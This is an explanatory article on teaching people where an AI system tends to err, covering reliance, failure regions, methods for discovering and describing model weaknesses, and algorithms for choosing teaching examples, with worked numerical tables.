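# Teaching Users Where an AI Errs: Examples, Learned Rules and Behavior Descriptions

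## What does it mean to teach people where an AI errs?

Teaching users where an AI errs is a way to improve the decisions people make with an AI's advice. Before or while using the system, a person learns which kinds of cases it tends to get wrong, and can then decide those cases alone and accept its answer on the rest. The method applies wherever an AI makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) mentions prostate cancer diagnosis and the screening of calls to child welfare hotlines.

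An AI with 80% overall accuracy may be right on nearly all cases of one kind and on few of another, and people are poor at guessing which is which. Cabrera and colleagues attribute this partly to people expecting AI systems to behave as humans do. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, give an example involving large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots: users who see a model write poems and answer intricate questions assume that it will also get simple arithmetic right. The models they examined, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, are now old, so the example may not hold for current systems.

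Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers often cannot repair a system's known failures in the short run. In interviews they cite, practitioners described fixing one problem only to see the model start failing in unrelated ways. The training data for a weak spot can also be expensive or hard to get, as with speech in many accents. Teaching users about the errors is an interim measure for people who have to work with the system anyway, and it must be repeated whenever an update changes where the system errs.

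### Reliance, mental models and failure regions

Someone who speaks little French, for example, might use an app to read voice messages from French relatives in English, and the app will translate some messages better than others. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, ran recorded French passages through Whisper, a widely used speech system, and found that English translations of passages about sports tended to score lower for quality than those of passages about science. They also identified rare words, names and noisy audio as sources of error.

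Relying on an AI means using its answer as one's own, as when the user reads the English sentence and acts on it. She overrelies when she accepts a wrong translation and goes to the match on the wrong day, and she underrelies when she rejects a correct one, for instance by paying a translator to redo it. Deferring to the AI means letting its answer stand instead of deciding oneself. Han and colleagues penalized both errors in their experiment. Participants lost points if they left a harmful mistranslation in place, and every sentence they sent for professional translation reduced the reward they could earn.

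Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude, and one can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. More reliance is also not always better, because someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without telling good advice from bad. Researchers want appropriate reliance, which the review defines as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

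Both errors predate modern AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance on automation "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". The same team used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported incidents, and found that reports involving overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread. In one well-known case, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had made up. Such reports show that overreliance occurs but cannot show how often, because unnoticed mistakes never reach a database.

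How often people rely on AI too much or too little varies across experiments. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people researched consumer products with an LLM-based search tool and tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. Underreliance was the more common error in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help. Teams missed 3.9% of the chances to correct themselves with the AI's advice, and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of missed chances rose to 64.5%.

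Which error a person makes depends largely on their mental model of the AI, meaning their beliefs about when it is right or wrong. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) represent the person as two functions. The predictor produces the person's own answer. The rejector, which represents the mental model, takes the case and the AI's message and returns 1 to use the AI's answer or 0 to use the person's own. In this framework, teaching changes only the rejector, not the AI or the person's own skill. The person's prior reliance is how they would use the AI before any teaching.

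A failure region is a describable group of cases on which an AI is wrong much more often than it is overall, as sports might be for the translation app. The description matters because users have to recognize new cases that belong to the group. Stringham and colleagues stress that "often" wrong does not mean "always" wrong, so a user who rejects every answer in a region will throw out some good ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an assembly-line game and found that people formed better mental models when a simple rule with few exceptions captured the AI's errors.

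### What knowing the region is worth

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on three quarters of cases and 35% of the time on the remaining quarter, its failure region. Its overall accuracy is then 80%. A person working alone is right 70% of the time, both inside and outside that region.

| What the person does | Calculation | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 70 | 70% |
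| Always accepts the AI | 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 35 | 80% |
| Overrules the AI only in the failure region | 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 70 | 88.75% |
| The same, but is right on only 40% of the cases there | 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 40 | 81.25% |
| The same, but is right on only 30% of the cases there | 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 30 | 78.75% |

The last column gives team accuracy, or how often the person's final answer is right when the AI assists. At 88.75%, the person with the AI does better than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. The gain over always accepting the AI's answer equals the region's share of all cases multiplied by the difference between the person's accuracy there and the AI's, which here is 0.25 × (70 − 35), or 8.75 points. If the person were right on 40% of the region's cases, the gain would shrink to 0.25 × (40 − 35), or 1.25 points.

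At 30% it turns negative, so the person should accept the AI's answer even though the AI is wrong on nearly two thirds of the region's cases. The person therefore needs to know both where the AI errs and whether they would do better there. This is why Mozannar and colleagues derive the right decision on each teaching case by comparing the person's expected error with the AI's. For the same reason, Stringham and colleagues list as an open problem what to tell users who realize they should not use an LLM but cannot do the task themselves. The reader of French voice messages is in that position. She does not know French, so knowing that the app is bad at sports helps her only if she can call her cousin or find a translator.

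The benefit also depends on how people relied on the AI before. Someone who always ignored this AI goes from 70% to 88.75% accuracy by learning where it fails. The whole gain comes from cases outside the failure region, where they now accept answers they used to reject. Someone who already avoided the AI only in that region, which covers a quarter of cases, gains nothing.

This assumes that the person applies the lesson perfectly. A user who recognizes only half of the region's cases, and needlessly overrules the AI on a tenth of the others, ends at 82.5%. Even perfect use of the lesson gives less than the 94% a person could reach by spotting every error. That figure is the AI's 80 right answers in a hundred plus 70% of the other 20, if the person is as accurate on those as on other cases. A user following a rule about a region still accepts the AI's scattered errors outside it and discards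 the AI's correct answers inside it.

The figures are less far-fetched than they may look. In one experiment, Cabrera and colleagues made up an AI's answers so that 95% were right in a main group of cases and 40% and 20% in two small groups. But they chose these accuracy rates themselves, and a real system's errors may not fall into such clear groups.

### Explanations, confidence scores and learning to defer

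Teaching people where an AI errs differs from explaining a single answer. For example, a program that judges whether a hotel review is fake might explain its answer by highlighting the words that weighed most in its judgment. Cabrera and colleagues write that an explanation describes why the AI produced an output, while a behavior description states what pattern its outputs follow. Mozannar and colleagues argue that an explanation also leaves out what users most need, which is how to weigh the AI's judgment against their own, and that it cannot account for anything the user knows and the AI does not. In several experiments that Cabrera and colleagues cite, explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and people working with the AI sometimes did worse than the person or the AI alone. A designer can still offer both, and a user who knows where the AI tends to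 fail may read its explanations there with more suspicion.

A confidence score estimates the chance that a particular answer is right. If the AI in the invented example gave accurate scores, they would average 35% in the failure region, and the person could compare each score with their own chance of being right without any teaching. But accurate scores are hard to get for language models. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that LLMs could not yet reliably express uncertainty and tended to state fabrications in the same fluent, confident language as facts. Users also see a score only once they have the answer, whereas a user who knows the failure region can decide beforehand not to ask. Where good scores exist, they can be used together with teaching.

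In learning to defer, a program decides for the person, having learned from data which cases the AI should answer and which should go to a human expert. In the invented example, a program that sent exactly the failure region to the person would reach the same 88.75%, and the person would need to know nothing about the AI. Such a program might do even better, because its rule for dividing the cases can be as complicated as the data require, while a rule for people has to be understandable. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) concede in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* that they could have used learning to defer if they had wanted only the most accurate division of labor.

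One reason to teach people instead is that law or accountability rules may forbid a machine to make the final decision in high-stakes settings. The 2021 paper by Mozannar and colleagues adds that conditions change after training, as when a hospital suddenly has many more patients, and that a doctor may know something about a patient that is missing from the AI's data. A person who makes every decision can adapt to new conditions and use such knowledge, and may notice new kinds of errors. New staff can also learn to work with the same AI in a way that suits their own abilities. These arguments rest on plausibility, and they assume that people will act on what they have learned.

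### Four steps and three forms of teaching

Stringham and colleagues set out the work as a pipeline of four steps.

1. Collect the model's errors. Researchers run the AI on cases with known answers and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Find and describe patterns in the errors. Han and colleagues did this partly by hand for speech translation, sorting the passages that went wrong by topic and by type of mistake; other researchers leave the grouping and the wording to algorithms.
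3. Teach the patterns. The description "linear equations in one variable" becomes the advice not to use the LLM for such equations, and users practice applying it. When this happens before they start using the AI, researchers speak of onboarding.
4. Test the result. An experiment compares people's decisions with and without the teaching, or measures error anticipation, which is how well people can say in advance whether the AI will get a case right.

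When an experiment shows no benefit, the teaching is not necessarily at fault, because a weakness in any step can spoil the outcome. The AI's errors may fall into too many small types for anyone to remember. The descriptions may be inaccurate, or users may apply an accurate description to the wrong cases. A test that scores only final answers also gives no credit to users who rightly avoid the AI but then get the question wrong on their own.

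Teaching takes three forms. A teaching example is a real case, picked by a person or an algorithm, that shows the AI succeeding or failing. In the onboarding that Mozannar and colleagues designed in 2021, learners answer each example, see how they and the AI did, and write down a lesson in their own words. A reliance rule is an instruction to use or ignore the AI on a named kind of case. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used an algorithm to derive such rules from records of people's decisions. A behavior description is a written statement of how the AI performs on a named kind of case. Cabrera and colleagues give this one: "our system incorrectly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time". With examples, learners have to work out the pattern themselves. A description gives users the pattern but leaves them to decide what to do about it, and a rule makes that decision for them too.

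## How are a model's failure regions found, and which are worth teaching?

To find failure regions, researchers start with cases where they already know whether the AI was right or wrong. A method then has to find groups of cases where errors are concentrated and describe what the cases in each group have in common. Even a clear description is no use if the AI does as well on the cases that fit it as on others.

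### Grouping by existing labels

Many test sets already have category labels, and the simplest method is to compute the AI's accuracy for each label. Stringham and colleagues did this with two sets. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, labels each question with a subject, such as virology or abstract algebra. MathCAMPS labels each of its 4,900 kindergarten through eighth-grade math problems with one of 49 teaching standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable.

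Existing labels use words that people understand, and the arithmetic is easy to check. But they reveal only the weak spots that match a label. If a model often failed on questions containing a negation, its errors would be spread across subjects and no subject would stand out. Many collections have no useful labels. A hospital's X-ray archive, for example, may not record the feature that leads the AI to err.

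### Clustering similar cases

When there are no labels to group cases by, a program can form the groups. Slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of cases, or slices, on which a model underperforms. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the need for it with models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. They often err on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapsed lung could be life-threatening.

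To group such images, a program turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images lie close together, and then looks for clusters. But the AI may be right as often in one cluster as in another, so Domino also uses the AI's errors, in three steps.

1. Embed. Domino uses an embedding model that has learned from images paired with text, so that pictures and phrases share one space. A photo of a snowy street lies close to the phrase "snowy street".
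2. Slice. The program assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden groups and searches for the groups that make the whole data set most probable. For each case and each group it computes P(group) × P(embedding | group) × [P(true label | group) × P(AI's prediction | group)]^γ.
3. Describe. The program averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the most common class in it, which leaves what is peculiar to the group. It then returns the phrase, out of thousands of candidates, whose embedding matches the remainder best.

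The bracket in the second step makes the grouping depend on the model's errors. Suppose a classifier that should detect birds also reports them in pictures of empty sky. These pictures share a true label ("no bird") and a wrong prediction ("bird"), so they fit best in a group of their own. The exponent γ sets how much weight labels and predictions get relative to visual similarity. At zero the program would ignore errors, and a high value yields groups with uniform errors that may have little else in common.

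Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with at least one known weak group, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain waves. They created the weak groups by making a type of case rare, by letting the correct answer correlate with something irrelevant, or by adding wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the group's true name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. Where the weakness came from a correlation, a crude baseline that sorted cases by type of error did better than Domino's grouping step.

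### Asking a language model to describe the mistakes

When the cases are texts, researchers can skip the clustering and ask a language model what the mistakes have in common. In their Direct method, Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the questions that another model had answered wrongly and asked it to list the most salient features. They told it to name specific characteristics and avoid vague words such as "complex".

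This method's weakness is that the describing model never receives the questions that the AI got right. If 60% of the mistakes involve fractions, fractions look like a failure pattern, even when 60% of the correct answers also involve fractions and the AI is therefore no worse at them.

One way to describe a model's failure regions is to contrast its mistakes with its correct answers. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 read samples from two sets of texts and propose descriptions of how they differ. A second program checked how often each description held on a larger sample, then re-ranked the descriptions. On 54 tasks, a mid-sized GPT-3 matched the human description 7% of the time without extra training or re-ranking, and 61% with both. A larger version with both reached 76%.

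A successor called D5, from Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, also takes a statement of what the user wants to learn. Without one, a system may report a difference that is true and useless, for instance that one set of texts is in English and the other in French. GPT-3 proposes 60 candidate descriptions from small samples. A smaller model then judges, text by text, whether each candidate applies, and the system discards those without a clear statistical difference between the sets. Applied to an AI's errors, the measure behind this check, which Zhong and colleagues call validity, is:

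validity = share of the wrong answers that fit the description − share of the right answers that fit it

If a description fits 40% of the AI's mistakes and 15% of its correct answers, its validity is 0.25. The fractions pattern above would score zero.

Zhong and colleagues caution that D5 finds correlations, not causes. Correlations are often enough for a user who only wants to predict errors. But suppose every fraction problem in the test set is also a long word problem, and the length causes the AI's errors. A user who has learned not to use the AI for fractions will then needlessly do short fraction problems by hand, and will accept wrong answers to long problems on other topics.

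### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods rely more on language models. EvalTree (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to describe the skill that each test question requires. It embeds these descriptions, clusters them, and repeatedly splits the clusters to build a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones. The language model then summarizes each branch. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions that required counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required analyzing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

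A statistical test finds the branches where accuracy is significantly below a threshold set by the user. EvalTree reports a branch only if its larger sub-branches are also weak, so that a model that does poorly on abstract algebra but well on basic operations isn't labeled "weak at algebra", which would steer users away from answers they could trust. Zeng and colleagues tested the method on simulated results with ten planted weaknesses per benchmark. For most lengths of the reported list, EvalTree matched the planted weaknesses better than two rival methods did, one of which contrasted failures with successes much like the 2022 system by Zhong, Snell and colleagues. However, Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests, so in a tree with many branches some will look weak by chance.

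EvalTree works with an existing test set, whereas *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write new questions and establish the correct answers using web searches and code. The search moves between unexplored topics and small variations on questions that the tested model has already failed. ProbeLLM then describes in words what went wrong in each failure and clusters the failures by question and description together. To name a cluster, a language model is given its most typical failures, along with failures at its edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs show where the failure stops, which a user needs to know when deciding about a borderline case.

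For DeepSeek-v3.2, this procedure yielded 10 clusters with an average of about 11 failures, where existing test sets had yielded 4 clusters averaging about 30. Finer groups help a developer, but a user would have more to remember. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the share, 31.7% to 50.5% of failures fit no cluster, and teaching regions cannot help users with those. GPT-4o mini failed 56% to 76% of the generated questions, depending on the topic area, but the search steers toward questions that the model fails, so these figures do not measure how often it will fail on ordinary ones.

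*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups test questions by which models pass and which fail them, ignoring the questions' content. With 2,664 tasks and 18 models, the method predicted failures across models with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models therefore share many of their weak spots, and some of what users learn about one model might carry over to the next.

Several of these methods describe how a model errs rather than which questions it errs on. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to sort errors into a general list of types seen in common models. Huang and colleagues group errors by how the model failed, because grouping by topic mixes different mistakes together. This makes sense for developers, but a user has to recognize a risky case before she knows whether the answer is wrong. A description such as "drops a condition halfway through" doesn't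 help her decide whether to ask the model, and at best tells her what to check in the answer.

Error types are also hard to label reliably. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort the math errors of twelve models into categories. One category, Compositional Collapse, covered cases where a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Half of the errors showed evidence for more than one category, so their labels depended on which category the program tested first. Depending on the order, 26.4% to 76.4% of errors were labeled Collapse.

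Native speakers of the eleven languages in the test then judged 179 of the answers. They agreed almost perfectly with Claude on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932 (1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance). On whether an error was a Collapse, their kappa with Claude was 0.093, while their kappa with a second group of native speakers was 0.659. When Beesetty gave Claude the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The low agreement therefore came mostly from the original prompt, which suggests that a category needs a precise definition and an example before anyone uses it to count errors or teaches it.

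Some apparent failure regions come from faults in the test. Beesetty found that the Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem had lost a necessary clause, so the question no longer matched its official answer, and the program had recorded the mismatch as faulty reasoning. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on one group of requests in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI responses. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied over those that refused. Someone has to read the cases in a group before presenting the group to users as a weakness.

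### How well the methods recover known patterns

Most researchers who propose a method test it with their own setup. Stringham and colleagues compared several methods on the same task. They treated a label in MMLU or MathCAMPS as a known failure pattern if the tested model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong. They then withheld the labels and checked whether each method's descriptions matched them.

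Besides Direct and D5, they tested two methods that cluster embeddings and have GPT-4o describe the clusters. One was IntegrAI, the algorithm Mozannar and colleagues used in 2023 to derive reliance rules. The other, Mapper Graphs, builds a network of overlapping clusters and merges neighbors as long as this improves a score that is higher for clusters with many errors and few right answers.

The language model o3-mini rated how closely each description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Each known pattern received the score of its best-matching description, and the researchers averaged these scores. As a check, a person also rated the Direct descriptions, and the two sets of scores differed by only 0.051 on average. According to Stringham and colleagues, a description that scores 4 generally has enough detail to teach from, while one that scores 3 often leaves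 out something important and may mislead.

| Tested model and data | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | no result |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
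| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU math | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Without reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, Direct scored between 2.86 and 4.47 over the seven rows. It averaged 3.58, against 2.98 for D5 and 2.89 for IntegrAI. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, with or without the traces. Stringham and colleagues conclude that noisy descriptions may explain why Mozannar and colleagues saw no benefit from teaching people about a language model's errors.

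Direct's lead did not hold in every setting. It tied with IntegrAI on GPT-4o and fell behind it on Claude Sonnet. When the methods also received the tested model's reasoning traces, IntegrAI scored higher than Direct on Claude Opus (3.25 to 3.00) and on MMLU health (2.83 to 2.17). The traces helped in some settings and hurt in others, where the descriptions tended to drift toward general remarks about how complex a problem was or how many steps it took. IntegrAI was designed to find cases where either the person or the AI does better, but Stringham and colleagues ran it without data about people.

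The highest scores may be partly due to an easy target. Subject labels are the kind of phrase a language model produces when summarizing a list of questions. On MMLU math, GPT-3.5-turbo also did badly enough in all five subjects for each to count as a known pattern, so a method could score well by naming the topics it saw, without telling hard questions from easy ones. This may be why Direct did so well without seeing any correct answers.

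The score also measures only whether the known patterns appear among the descriptions. It does not penalize false descriptions or give credit for finding a real weakness that has no matching label. A model newer than GPT-4o might also write better descriptions.

### Whether people can use the groups

In most work on slice discovery, researchers judge for themselves whether the groups their method finds make sense. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether other people draw correct conclusions from such groups. They trained an image model to detect everyday objects and applied two slice discovery methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, to photos of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, they drew random samples of the photos in which the model had missed the object.

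Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of up to 20 photos and described in writing where they thought the model did badly. For one group, all three students who saw it wrote that the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. The researchers were able to check 136 of the 180 descriptions by gathering photos that fit each one and measuring the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general.

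When students wrote descriptions from random errors, 35% were correct, compared with 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's improvement over random errors was statistically significant. So a good method helps, but about a quarter of the descriptions students wrote with Domino were still wrong.

The students could not have spotted the false descriptions by how well they fit the photos. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because slice discovery methods look for errors, they may pick out the failures within a larger group and leave out the successes. A student who sees 18 photos of skiers in fog, most of them failures, will reasonably blame the fog, even if the model handles hundreds of other foggy photos well.

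The students also disagreed with each other. The three who saw each group all gave it the same meaning for only 25% of the groups, and gave three different meanings for 30%. A company that showed users clusters of mistakes and left them to work out the pattern would therefore teach different people different lessons. It would do better to write one description, test it on new cases, and teach that.

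The study was small, and its participants had training in machine learning, which most users lack. It also tested the kind of conclusion a developer would draw, not whether anyone then made better decisions. There is little later evidence. Huang and colleagues report that human evaluators found the failure groups from ProbeLLM coherent and useful for diagnosis. But coherence did not predict correctness in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, so this result does not show whether users could rely on the groups. Users can also misapply an accurate description. In the user study by Stringham and colleagues, some participants applied descriptions to questions they did not fit.

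### Which regions deserve teaching

People can remember only a few rules, so someone has to choose among the regions. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures.

coverage = wrong answers in the group ÷ all of the AI's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group ÷ right answers in the group

Coverage measures how much of the problem a lesson addresses, and the error ratio indicates how cautious a user should be about the AI's answers in the group. An error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, or an error rate of one third.

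Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The table shows three groups of these questions. The last column gives the change in the number of right answers if a person who is right 70% of the time answers the whole group instead of the AI.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Change if the person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversions | 60 | 40 | 30% | 1.5 | +30 |
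| Word problems | 110 | 390 | 55% | 0.28 | −40 |
| Roman numerals | 8 | 2 | 4% | 4 | +5 |

Word problems contain more than half of all errors, but avoiding the AI there would do harm, because it is right 78% of the time. The AI does worst on Roman numerals, but they rarely come up. Unit conversions are the group to teach. The validity measure from D5 is coverage minus the share of all right answers that fall in the group. It also ranks unit conversions first, at 0.25, followed by word problems at 0.06 and Roman numerals at 0.04. Because it ranks word problems above Roman numerals, it doesn't replace the error ratio.

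Stringham and colleagues counted the groups that passed an error ratio cutoff of 0.5. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had one such group, covering 11.2% of its errors, and GPT-3.5-turbo had five, covering 37.6%. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo passed the cutoff in two health subjects, which covered 36.7% of its health errors, and in all five math subjects, which covered 100% of its math errors.

These counts show that teachable groups exist, at least for these models, but also that teaching them has limits. A user who learned GPT-4o's one weak group perfectly would still have no warning of nearly 89% of its errors on these problems. The 100% for MMLU math overstates the value of teaching, because the lesson amounts to not using the model for math.

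The number of failure patterns depends on the model as much as on the test. If two research teams used the same math problems and the same cutoff, one with GPT-4o and the other with GPT-3.5-turbo, the first team's participants would have one pattern to learn and the second team's would have five. If the experiments then gave different results on whether teaching works, the choice of model alone might explain the difference.

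The cutoff is a matter of judgment. In medicine, an error rate of one in four might already deserve a warning. Stringham and colleagues recommend setting the threshold together with the people affected, or reporting results for several thresholds, which takes more work because each needs its own test with users. The ratio is also undefined when the AI gets everything in a group wrong, since there are no right answers to divide by. Stringham and colleagues left out one math standard with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis, although such a group would be the clearest lesson for users.

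Both measures describe only the AI, but a region is worth teaching only if the person does better there than the AI. With an error ratio of r, the person must be right on more than 1 ÷ (1 + r) of the cases. That threshold is two thirds at the cutoff of 0.5, and 40% for the unit conversions, whose ratio is 1.5. Many adults could probably beat two thirds on grade-school fractions if they took their time. Virology was one of GPT-3.5-turbo's known weak subjects, but someone guessing among four options is right only 25% of the time.

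Choosing lessons therefore requires data on how well the intended users perform in each region and whether they already avoid the AI there. Stringham and colleagues did not collect such data for their count, so they assumed the worst case, in which people would otherwise use the AI.

Choosing which failures to teach may get harder as models improve. Huang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT and Mistral models and found that the newer versions' failures fell into fewer, tighter clusters in specialized fields. One isolated cluster concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in atomic physics. A physicist might want to know about that weakness, but most users would never encounter it, and teaching it to them would displace a lesson they could use.

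## Can a few well-chosen examples teach people when to defer?

Once a team has decided which failure region to teach, it can teach it with a few examples. An example is concrete and needs no carefully worded description, but learners may generalize from it too broadly or too narrowly. Someone who sees a translation app garble a message about a soccer match might stop trusting it on soccer, on all sports, or on anything from the same sender.

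In 2021, Mozannar and colleagues tried to control what people conclude from examples. They made a mathematical model of how a person generalizes from an example, built an algorithm that uses the model to choose examples, and tested its choices on crowd workers.

### A model of the learner

Research in cognitive science suggests that people often make decisions by recalling similar past experiences. The model builds on this idea and assumes that a person starts with a habit of reliance, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure of their own answer. Each teaching example then overrides the habit, but only for cases that resemble that example.

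To make this exact, let K(a, b) stand for how similar two cases seem to the person, with higher values for more similar cases. Every remembered example zᵢ has a cutoff γᵢ, and it bears on a new case z only if K(z, zᵢ) > γᵢ. The person then decides as follows:

- If no remembered example bears on the case, follow the prior habit.
- If some do, add up the similarities of those that taught "use the AI", do the same for those that taught "answer it yourself", and follow the larger total.

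Mozannar and colleagues call the cutoff a radius because it sets the size of the neighborhood around an example, although a higher cutoff makes the neighborhood smaller.

Suppose the user of the translation app remembers one garbled message about soccer and one well-translated message about a chemistry exam. A new message about a handball game resembles only the soccer message, so she asks her cousin to translate it. A message about a soccer player's drug test resembles both, but it is closer to the soccer message (a similarity of, say, 0.7 versus 0.5), so she asks her cousin again. A message about a wedding resembles neither, so she does what she has always done.

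To choose examples for a real person, researchers would need to know how often that person errs on each kind of case, when they already tend to defer, and which cases they see as similar. Mozannar and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates from past decisions, testing people to learn their habits, and using embeddings in place of their sense of similarity. Embeddings are easy to get but may be a poor substitute. For example, two messages can be close in an embedding because they share vocabulary, while the user groups messages by sender.

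### Choosing the examples

The algorithm starts from a collection of cases with known answers and works out the right choice for each one:

rᵢ = 1 (use the AI) if the person's expected loss on case i ≥ the AI's expected loss on case i; otherwise rᵢ = 0 (answer it yourself)

In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, so the expected loss is the chance of a wrong answer.

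The algorithm then builds the teaching set D one example at a time. L(D) is the total loss, over the whole collection, of a person who has learned from D. At each step, the algorithm tries every remaining case z with every permitted cutoff γ and adds the pair that leaves the lowest loss:

(z, γ) = arg min L(D ∪ {(z, γ)})

Computer scientists call such a procedure greedy because each step takes the biggest immediate gain, regardless of later steps. Each cutoff must equal the similarity between the example and some other case in the collection, which keeps the number of options finite. It must also produce a neighborhood in which at least a share α of the cases have the same right choice as the example. With α = 1, the lesson is correct for the whole neighborhood, while with α = 0, the algorithm may pick a large neighborhood in which the lesson is sometimes wrong, provided that the gains outweigh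 the losses.

For α = 1, Mozannar and colleagues prove a guarantee:

L(greedy set) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best set) + (1/e) × L(no teaching)

Since e is about 2.718, the weights are roughly 0.63 and 0.37. The best set means the best one of the same size as the greedy set. Suppose an untaught person would get 30 of 100 cases wrong, and the best nine examples would reduce that to 10. Nine greedily chosen examples would then leave at most 0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 30, or about 17, wrong. The greedy set achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set does.

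The proof works because, at α = 1, a new example changes decisions only on cases that no earlier example covers, and it never makes those decisions worse. A further example can therefore add less as the set covers more cases. Mathematicians have long known that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best result when gains shrink in this way. Finding the smallest set that brings the loss on a separate group of cases below a target is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large collections.

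The guarantee assumes a learner who adopts exactly the neighborhood the algorithm intended and whose own skill never changes. A real learner who sees the AI fail on a question about a musician may decide that it is bad at questions about people. That lesson is too broad and replaces some good decisions with bad ones, which cannot happen under the proof's assumptions. A lesson that is too narrow does no harm but leaves some cases uncovered.

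Mozannar and colleagues simulated some of these departures from the model. Their simulated person was more accurate than the AI but deferred to it too often, and learned from 30 examples. The table shows how far accuracy fell short of what the best possible choices would achieve.

| Condition | Points below the best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| The algorithm knows the person, and the person learns perfectly | 6.4 |
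| The algorithm does not know the prior habit | 6.9 |
| The person misjudges the neighborhoods | 9.7 |
| The algorithm does not know where the person errs | 13.5 |
| All three problems at once | 15.1 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

Not knowing the person's habit hardly mattered, but not knowing their weak spots lowered accuracy by about seven points. With all three problems at once, teaching raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, which is within the variation between simulations. However, the algorithm's estimates of the person's error rates could be off by as much as 25 percentage points without a noticeable drop in accuracy.

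### Four steps for each example

The choice of example determines what the learner should conclude from it. The lesson has four steps meant to lead the learner to that conclusion.

1. Answer. The learner works on the case as they would on the job, either answering it or leaving it to the AI.
2. Get feedback. The learner finds out the correct answer, the AI's answer, and whether using the AI was the right choice.
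3. Compare. The learner sees two more cases, one from just inside the neighborhood and one that marks its boundary, where the opposite choice is right. A list of typical words from the neighborhood accompanies them.
4. Write the lesson. The learner writes a sentence that describes the kind of case and says whether to use the AI on it.

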